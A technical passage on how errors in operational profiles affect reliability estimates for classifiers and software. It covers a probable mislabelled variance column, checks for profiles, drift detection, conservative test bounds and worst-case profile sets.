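The printed bound does fit if 0.000004 is already a standard deviation. The same holds, within rounding, for the two synthetic datasets.

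| Dataset | Mean | "Variance" | Printed bound | Bound if the column holds variances | Bound if it holds standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens problem | 0.004891 | 0.000004 | 0.004899 | 0.0088 | 0.004899 |
| Sparse synthetic data | 0.008290 | 0.000014 | 0.008319 | 0.0156 | 0.008317 |
| Dense synthetic data | 0.005249 | 0.000002 | 0.005252 | 0.0080 | 0.005253 |

The numbers would look the same if the column really held variances and the software had forgotten to take the square root. In that case the correct bound would be 0.0088. For the Siemens problem, however, the formula rules this out. V cannot exceed Σ E[λ_i²] E[p_i²]. Since λ_i is at most 1, E[λ_i²] is at most E[λ_i]. With a bandwidth of 0.2, no kernel weight on this grid can exceed 0.000064, so E[p_i²] is at most 0.000064 E[p_i]. The variance is therefore at most

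0.000064 × 0.004891 = 0.0000003,

less than a tenth of the printed value. The likeliest explanation is a wrong column heading, with a bound that follows correctly from the formula.

The error seems to have gone uncorrected. Dong and colleagues reprint the same figures, and so does the manuscript in the University of Liverpool's repository. The README for *ReAsDL*, the public code for the experiments, doesn't mention a correction.

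A standard deviation of 0.000004 is also hard to believe, because it is only 0.08% of the mean. An assessor would need about 300 million independent labelled inputs to estimate a λ of 0.0049 that precisely by ordinary testing.

Shared errors between neighbouring cells explain part of the gap between the upper bound and the test error of 0.018. The plain average of 0.002982 over 62,500 cells means the λ_i add up to 186, so at least 186 cells have failures. If the standard deviation came entirely from the weights, and the weights of the failing cells moved together, the correct standard deviation would be at least about 14 times larger. A factor of 14 would raise the upper bound only to 0.0050, still far below the test error. Allowing for covariance is therefore unlikely to close the gap, and a bias in the weights or the failure probabilities is the more plausible cause.

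Smoothing could be one source of bias. According to the README of *ReAsDL*, the classifiers for the synthetic datasets were random forests, whose output is constant within small rectangles. If an empty cell lies inside one such rectangle, the classifier gives every point in it the same label, so the vote on the cell's label is unanimous and the estimated failure probability is zero. Most of the estimated failures are therefore probably in cells that the forest's class boundary crosses. These cells form a strip far narrower than the bandwidth. The estimated density is highest near this boundary. If the true density has a sharper peak there, the kernel estimate gives the strip too little weight and λ̂ is too low. The size of this effect depends on the true density, which can't be determined from the published figures.

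### Weight errors in the version for images

For images, Dong and colleagues leave out the variance of the weights. Their formula includes only the variance from randomly choosing the k norm balls they test. They explicitly assume that errors in the weights and in the balls' failure probabilities are negligible by comparison, and argue that this holds when both estimators are fairly reliable and k is much smaller than the number of records.

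Because of the second condition, the assumption becomes weaker as more balls are tested. Testing k balls reduces the sampling error in proportion to 1/√k, but it doesn't reduce the errors in the weights. Suppose λ is 0.05, the λ_i have a standard deviation of 0.1, and errors in the weights shift the estimate by 0.01. With 100 balls of roughly equal weight, the sampling error is also 0.01. With 10,000 it is 0.001, so the bound is tight around a figure that is wrong by ten times the sampling error. Dong and colleagues plot their estimates against k and take the values where the curves settle, at large k, where the assumption is weakest.

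The weights are also unlikely to be reliable. By the earlier benchmark, MNIST has barely enough images for a rough kernel estimate in eight dimensions, and CIFAR10 has far too few for one in sixteen.

If every weight is too high by the same factor, the failure figure doesn't change, because the formula divides by the sum of the weights. Only error that varies with the failure probability changes the figure. Smoothing lowers the density of common images relative to rare ones, which makes the weights more equal. Equal weights are correct for balls drawn from records of use, so a bandwidth that is too wide may partly offset the larger error of counting the density twice.

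## How can a profile be checked, and a claim allow for its being wrong?

The error in an estimate of an invented profile is easy to calculate because the true profile is known. An assessor of a real system has only records. She can check her estimate against records she did not use to build it, but her claim has to allow for errors that such checks miss.

### Held-out likelihood

The assessor sets aside some trips, fits the profile to the rest, and averages the logarithm of the estimated probability over the held-out records. A higher average is better. A wrong profile scores lower than the true one by an expected

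Σ p_i log(p_i/p̂_i),

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. She never learns the true profile's score, so she can rank candidates but can't tell how far the best one is from the truth.

The ranking can also be the wrong one for reliability. Profile A in the previous section had the wrong probabilities for rainy days and clear nights but gave the right λ. Profile B had a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.02 for rainy nights and gave a λ that was 22% too low.

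| | Profile A | Profile B |
|---|---|---|
| Error in λ | none | −22% |
| Expected loss of log probability per record | 0.0388 | 0.0039 |
| Mismatch with the expected counts of 200 new records | 18.1 | 2.0 |

B has a much higher likelihood. (The last row is for the next check.) Common cells dominate the average, so an error in a rare region barely changes it. Suppose a region has a true probability of 0.0001 and the profile gives it 0.00001. The loss is 0.00014 per record, and it would take about 108,000 independent records for that loss to be twice its standard error. If the classifier always fails in that region, the error in λ is 0.00009, which is 90% of a 0.0001 target.

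If a profile gives a cell a probability of exactly zero, a single held-out record in that cell makes the score minus infinity, so plain counts on a fine partition always fail this check.

Likelihoods of latent codes are comparable only if the codes come from the same encoder. For example, doubling every number in all of an encoder's 8-number codes lowers every log density by 8 ln 2, or about 5.5, without changing the probability of any set of images.

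### Predicted and observed counts

For the next check, the assessor chooses a few regions that she can recognise in the images, such as the van's four combinations of light and weather. She adds up the estimated cell probabilities in each region and compares the predictions with n new records. The usual measure is Pearson's statistic,

Σ (n_i − n p̂_i)²/(n p̂_i).

With four regions, a correct profile scores above 7.8 only about 5% of the time. For 200 new records, the expected counts are 140, 40, 16 and 4. Profile A then scores 18.1, so the check will probably reject it even though it gives the right λ. Profile B scores 2.0 and will probably pass, but with 1,000 records its score rises to 10.1.

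A more relevant comparison is between λ̂ and the average failure probability of the cells in which the new records fall. The expected difference is zero for profile A and 0.00099 for profile B, which is two standard errors with about 790 records.

Counts can't reveal errors in how the profile distributes probability within a region. If the profile has the right share of rainy nights but too little heavy rain among them, every count will still match the profile. Smaller regions reveal more of these errors, but each contains fewer records. Even if none of 10,000 independent records falls in a region, its probability could still be 0.0003.

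The assessor can also check all the unusual inputs together. She draws a large sample from the fitted density and finds the density level that 1% of the sample falls below. If the fit is right, about 100 of 10,000 new records should also fall below that level. A count of 300 would mean that the fitted density gives unusual inputs too little weight. But a count close to 100 does not show that every rare condition has the right weight, because too much weight on fog can offset too little on snow.

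### Two-sample tests against newer data

A two-sample test asks whether two sets of records could have come from the same distribution. It needs no regions chosen in advance. One version trains a classifier to tell old records from new ones and measures its accuracy on records it has not seen. With equal numbers of each, the best possible accuracy is

(1 + D)/2,

where D is the total variation distance between the two distributions. If they are identical, no classifier can do better than 50% in the long run. If D is 0.01, the best one reaches 50.5%, and telling that apart from 50% by two standard errors takes about 40,000 test records.

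Counting takes far fewer records when the assessor already suspects the right condition. Suppose the share of rainy nights rises from 0.01 to 0.02 and the share of clear days falls to match. The difference in the share of rainy nights between the two sets reaches two standard errors with about 1,200 records in each set.

An accuracy clearly above 50% shows that use has changed, but an accuracy of 50% may only mean that the classifier was too weak to find the difference, so passing the test puts no upper limit on D. The test also misses any loss common to both logs. If the old and new logs are each missing half their rainy nights, the two sets will match and the test will not detect the omission.

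The assessor should compare whole trips, because frames from one trip resemble each other. A classifier that recognises individual trips will therefore separate the old and new data even when use has not changed. She can split the data by trip before training, then shuffle the labels "old" and "new" among trips many times to see what accuracy chance alone produces.

### Other bandwidths and encoders

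Some errors come from the assessor's choices, and refitting with different choices can expose those errors. For the Gaussian cluster in which a classifier fails within 0.02 of the centre, the true λ is 0.0198. The average kernel estimates are as follows.

| Bandwidth | Average estimate of λ |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.0012 |
| 0.2 | 0.0040 |
| 0.1 | 0.0100 |
| 0.05 | 0.0159 |

If an assessor halved the bandwidth from 0.2, her estimate would more than double. The bootstrap does not reveal this sensitivity because it keeps the bandwidth fixed. Below some bandwidth, the estimate stops changing steadily as the bandwidth shrinks and varies from sample to sample instead, and only more data will reduce that variation.

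She can do the same with autoencoders trained from different starting points or with longer codes. Cells from different autoencoders do not correspond, so she has to compare the resulting values of λ and the shares of recognisable regions. If these vary widely, she has reason to distrust all the fits. Agreement is weaker evidence in the fits' favour, since every autoencoder may remove raindrops and every fit uses the same log.

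### Use that changes over time

A profile can become wrong within months, so it needs repeated checks. An assessor who runs a two-sample test every week at the 5% level can expect two or three false alarms a year, so continuous monitoring needs a method that controls false alarms over the whole period.

A standard one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The assessor picks the present profile q₀ and a changed profile q₁ that she wants to detect. After each new record x_t she updates

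S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log(q₁(x_t)/q₀(x_t))),

and she raises an alarm when S_t passes a threshold. Records that fit the changed profile better push the sum up, and the others pull it down towards zero.

Suppose the van's share of rainy nights doubles from 0.02 to 0.04. Each rainy-night record adds 0.693 to the detector's sum, and each other record subtracts 0.021. With a threshold of 11.5, false alarms are at least 100,000 records apart on average if the records are independent. After the change, the sum rises by about 0.0079 per record, so the alarm comes after roughly 1,500 records. If a cell's probability doubles from 0.00002 to 0.00004, the alarm takes about 1.5 million records at the same threshold. The detector is therefore slowest in rare regions, where a change can affect a failure figure most.

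Detection only tells the assessor that her profile is out of date. To keep it current, she can update a kernel density with every record:

f̂_t(x) = (1 − a) f̂_(t−1)(x) + (a/h^d) K((x − X_t)/h).

Each new bump enters with weight a, then loses weight as more records arrive. The estimate behaves as if it had (2 − a)/a equally weighted records, about 2,000 when a is 0.001. A smaller a makes the estimate steadier but slower to react. By the earlier benchmark, a rough density in eight dimensions takes 43,700 independent records. That requires an a of about 0.00005, at which a record still has half its weight after 15,000 more have arrived.

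Storing every bump is impractical on a long stream, so streaming methods usually keep a fixed number and merge close neighbours, which adds blur. Forgetting does more harm to estimates for rare conditions. With a = 0.001, a record loses 99.995% of its weight over the next 10,000 inputs. If a cell receives one input in 10,000, its estimated probability is therefore close to zero most of the time, as it would be for snow by August, and jumps whenever an input arrives.

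The assessor can get round this by estimating the shares of a few broad conditions from recent records, and the density within each condition from the whole history. This works if, for example, snowy scenes look much the same every winter and only their frequency changes.

Some changes require more than new weights. Zhao recommends tying reliability claims for language models to a version and stating which changes in the service, its use or its measurement require a new assessment.

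### What happened when software engineers used wrong profiles

Several studies of conventional software looked at how much a wrong profile matters in practice. Most used reliability-growth models, which fit a curve to the failures that occur during testing, while developers remove faults, and extrapolate it to predict the failure rate in use.

*Sensitivity of field failure intensity to operational profile errors* (Musa, 1994) examines how errors in a profile affect estimates of the failure rate in the field. According to *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty* (Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo, 2020), Musa found that the error in the estimated failure rate was less than a fifth of the error in the occurrence probability in 99.4% of the configurations.

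The arithmetic of the cell sum suggests why. Suppose the assessor gets one probability p_i wrong by a relative error e and rescales the others to compensate. If cell i produces a share s_i of all failures, λ changes by the relative amount

e (s_i − p_i)/(1 − p_i).

The fraction is small when no operation accounts for much of the use or many of the failures. For the van, it is within Musa's one fifth for rainy days (0.03) and clear nights (0.11), but not for rainy nights (0.43) or clear days (−1.8). One fifth is therefore not a general rule, even when only one probability is wrong, and a smoothed profile has thousands wrong in the same direction.

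Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996), in *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs testing accuracy*, used a program whose faults they knew in advance, so they could measure its true reliability as testing went on. They compared these measurements with the predictions of several growth models for various profiles. Errors in the profile did not heavily affect the predictions, but the effect depended on how accurately the program had been tested.

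In *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, Chen, Mathur and Rego generated random flow graphs to represent programs, introduced errors into the profiles and ran four growth models. The error in the estimates grew nonlinearly with the error in the profile, and they concluded that the field needed more robust models. Pietrantuono and colleagues describe this growth as linear, which contradicts the original abstract. The cell sum is linear in the weights, so the nonlinearity must come from elsewhere, presumably the fitted curves, because a different profile changes when each fault appears.

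In *Sensitivity of Software System Reliability to Usage Profile Changes*, Weyns and Runeson (2007) replaced repeated experiments with a calculation. They modeled a system as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one, and derived the uncertainty in the system's reliability from many independent changes in the usage probabilities. In *Sensitivity of Website Reliability to Usage Profile Changes*, Weyns and Höst (2007) applied this kind of model to a web server and took both the profile and its uncertainty from the server's log files.

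A study by Kamavaram and Goševa-Popstojanova, *Sensitivity of Software Usage to Changes in the Operational Profile*, concludes from three case studies that rarely executed components are the most sensitive. That would matter a great deal here, but the figures behind it are upper limits on the change. In their hypothetical program, the limit on the relative change is 0.9 for the busiest component and 6.5 for the rarest. Solving the changed chain gives an actual rise of 17% for both. (The printed change has to be added to the original probabilities, because subtracting it would make one of them negative.)

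None of this transfers easily to a classifier with millions of cells. The programs had few classes of operation, so testers could run every class many times. A program's fault may also affect many operations, which evens out the λ_i and makes the weights matter less. A classifier's failures, by contrast, can lie in a thin strip of its input space that no record has reached. With millions of cells, most weights come from a smoothing assumption. Neighbouring cells share the errors of that assumption, so independent changes of the kind that Weyns and Runeson analyse would understate them. Pasquini and colleagues' condition about accurate testing is the hardest to meet, since most cells have no tests.

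### Testing under one profile and operating under another

The primary protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station was tested on 5,000 simulated demands to support a claimed failure probability of 0.001. This claim assumes that the tests follow the operational profile. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out what can still be claimed when the tests don't follow that profile.

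Suppose the system passes n_i tests in demand class i, for every class, without a single failure. If its failure probabilities are q_i, the chance of this result is Π (1 − q_i)^(n_i). For a confidence of 1 − α, the assessor keeps every set of q_i for which the chance is at least α, and looks for the one with the highest Σ p_i q_i. Since (1 − q_i)^(n_i) is never more than exp(−n_i q_i), she stays on the safe side by requiring only that

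Σ n_i q_i ≤ ln(1/α).

This works like a budget. Raising q_i costs n_i per unit and adds p_i per unit to the failure probability. The worst case spends the whole budget on the class with the highest ratio of use to tests, so that

λ ≤ max(p_i/n_i) × ln(1/α).

If the N tests follow the profile and all pass, the upper bound on the failure probability is ln(1/α)/N at confidence 1 − α. If the tests don't follow the profile, that bound is multiplied by the largest ratio of a class's share in use to its share of the tests. Suppose the van's classifier passes 10,000 tests drawn from the van's profile, which gives a 95% bound of 0.0003. Rainy nights are 20 times as common for the freight lorry, so the same tests give a bound of 0.006 for the lorry.

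Bishop and Povyakalo's example has 3,000 tests in five classes. If the classes occur in the same proportions in use as in the tests, the 95% bound is 0.001. The table shows the effect of raising class 3's share of use from 0.002 to 0.102 and lowering class 5's share by the same amount.

| Class | Tests passed | Share of use after the change | (p_i/n_i) × ln(1/α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 0.078 | 0.0010 |
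| 2 | 540 | 0.180 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.102 | **0.0509** |
| 4 | 720 | 0.240 | 0.0010 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 0.400 | 0.0008 |

The bound is the largest figure in the last column, about 0.051. The exact worst case is 0.040. An earlier formula by Ehrenberger, ln(1/α) Σ p_i²/n_i, gives about 0.006 for the same case, though Bishop and Povyakalo print 0.002. Both values are far below the exact worst case, so the formula is unsafe when the profiles differ.

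Extra tests in rare classes protect against errors in the profile without adding much testing. If any class may be up to 0.1 more common than expected, adding 300 tests to class 3 lowers the worst-case bound to about 0.0023. Adding 300 to every class, which increases the original total by half, keeps it at 0.001. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) similarly uses a sensitivity analysis to find the parts of the profile where a change would matter most, and adds tests there. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) treats the choice of tests as an optimisation over an uncertain profile, because a plan that is best for one profile can do badly under another.

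The method works poorly with fine cells. An untested cell uses none of the budget, so its failure probability is 1 in the worst case. The bound is therefore at least the total probability of the untested cells, which is 0.90 for the invented log B if the assessor tests only occupied cells.

On the unit square, she could test every cell. If she could show that no cell's true probability exceeds 0.000064, the most that a kernel with h = 0.2 can assign, two passed tests in each of the 62,500 cells would give a bound just below 0.0001. This would take 125,000 tests, compared with 30,000 drawn from a known profile. But the kernel's limit applies only to the estimate, so a cell's true probability in real use could be higher. The bound also requires every test to pass.

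### Giving the profile its own distribution

Pietrantuono and colleagues object that conservative bounds make verification longer and more expensive than necessary. They treat the profile as uncertain and average over the uncertainty. They give the class probabilities a Dirichlet distribution, which the assessor updates by adding the observed counts to its parameters, and they give each class's failure probability a Beta distribution, the two-outcome version of the Dirichlet. Together these produce a full distribution for λ, from which the assessor can calculate a percentile or the chance of no failures in the next thousand demands.

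Their worked example is a web service with five classes of request. In 4,000 requests it fails five times.

| Profile | Expected λ |
|---|---|
| Assumed before release | 0.00265 |
| Shares of the first and third classes swapped | 0.00523 |
| All classes equally likely | 0.00365 |
| Learned from the 4,000 requests | 0.00249 |

The assumed profile fails a count check because it predicts 200 requests in the fifth class and the log has 400. Correcting this barely changes the expected λ, because that class is not much worse than average.

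Given the distributions of the learned profile and the failure rates, sampling error in the profile contributes a standard deviation of only about 0.00003 to λ, while uncertainty in the failure rates contributes about 0.0008. Swapping two shares moves the estimate by 0.0026, far more than is plausible under the Dirichlet distribution. The method therefore accounts well for the uncertainty from a short log, but hardly at all for the error from a log that records the wrong use. It does include the covariances between the class probabilities, which the variance formula for classifiers leaves out.

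When use changes over time, one method is to run several Dirichlet models side by side, each with a different length of history. After every batch of requests, the method keeps the model that gave the new counts the highest likelihood. In one example, the profile changes moderately after 800 requests. The model with no history then predicts better for about 5,000 requests, until the new records sufficiently outnumber the old ones.

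The method was tested on five web services for processing text, each with four to six classes, and the tests gave every class an equal share. The "true" profiles were generated rather than measured, by randomly changing each class's share by up to 0.3 or 0.7 and then rescaling. The table gives the average error in λ after a further change partway through operation.

| | Changes up to 0.3 | Changes up to 0.7 |
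|---|---|---|
| Estimate from testing only | 0.048 | 0.084 |
| Updated with all records | 0.029 | 0.054 |
| Updated with the chosen history | 0.005 | 0.019 |

The gain is large, but each figure comes from one run per service. For one service, after 2,500 requests under the new profile, the estimate was 0.094 and the true value was 0.029. The method also assumes that use within each class stays the same, as the two-speed density does, and it relies on failures observed in operation. In these runs with a changing profile, the services failed on 2% to 29% of requests. At a λ of 0.0001, the same number of requests would usually contain no failure.

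### The worst profile in a set

An assessor who doesn't trust any single distribution over profiles can state a set of profiles and report the largest λ in it. Suppose she estimates λ at 0.001, the worst cell fails half the time, and the true profile may lie within a total variation distance of 0.02 from hers. The worst profile takes 0.02 of the probability from cells that never fail and gives it all to the worst cell:

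0.001 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.011.

Moving only 2% of the probability makes the claim eleven times weaker. If some untested cell might always fail, the figure is 0.021.

The set's shape matters as much as its size. For the van, with an estimated λ of 0.0045, four plausible sets lead to quite different results.

| Set of profiles | Largest λ |
|---|---|
| Total variation distance up to 0.02 | 0.0065 |
| Rainy nights up to 0.05, the rest in proportion | 0.0074 |
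| Every cell within a factor of 2 | 0.0080 |
| Any mixture of van and lorry use | 0.0441 |

None of these requires a search over every profile. With limits on each cell, the assessor starts every cell at its lower limit and assigns the remaining probability in order of λ_i, highest first. For mixtures of known profiles, λ is linear in the weights, so one of the known profiles always gives the largest λ. A fleet operator with a known profile for each of ten depots therefore only has to calculate λ ten times.

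It is harder to justify the size of the set. A two-sample test can prove that D is at least some value but cannot show that it is at most 0.02, and an imprecise Dirichlet interval does not allow for a biased log. The assessor may do better to turn the calculation round and ask how large an error would break the claim:

D = (target − λ̂)/(largest λ_i − smallest λ_i).

With an estimate of 0.001, a target of 0.002 and λ_i between 0 and 0.5, the records would have to misplace at least 0.002 of the inputs, or one in 500, for the true value to reach the target. Whoever makes the claim then has to argue that the records misplaced fewer than that. An engineer who knows the routes and the loggers can at least discuss whether this is true, but would find it hard to discuss a confidence level.

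### Varying the profile of a language model

Studies of language models have started to include this kind of sensitivity analysis. Tunctürk and colleagues let the share of substances with one hazard statement range from 0.05 to 0.35 in their chemical-hazard pipeline, which widened the failure interval from 0.0264 to 0.0382. They conclude that, for this illustrative range, the evidence about the models limits the result more than the evidence about use does.

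That conclusion depends on the range they chose for the share. Based on their figures for the two classes, the profile would contribute as much as the models if the share could lie anywhere between 0 and about 0.65, which is not an unreasonable range for a new product without a usage log. With only two classes and nine substances, the study also can't show what would happen if failures were concentrated in a small part of one class.

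A profile of task shares also leaves out the order in which tasks arrive. In *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) let a model's chance of success depend on a hidden state that carries over between tasks in a session. Their experiments suggest that ignoring this dependence may lead to overconfident estimates. They kept the profile itself static and built the sessions from benchmark questions.

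The profiles in this work are nearly all assumptions, including the benchmark weights of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues and Zhao's two illustrative users.
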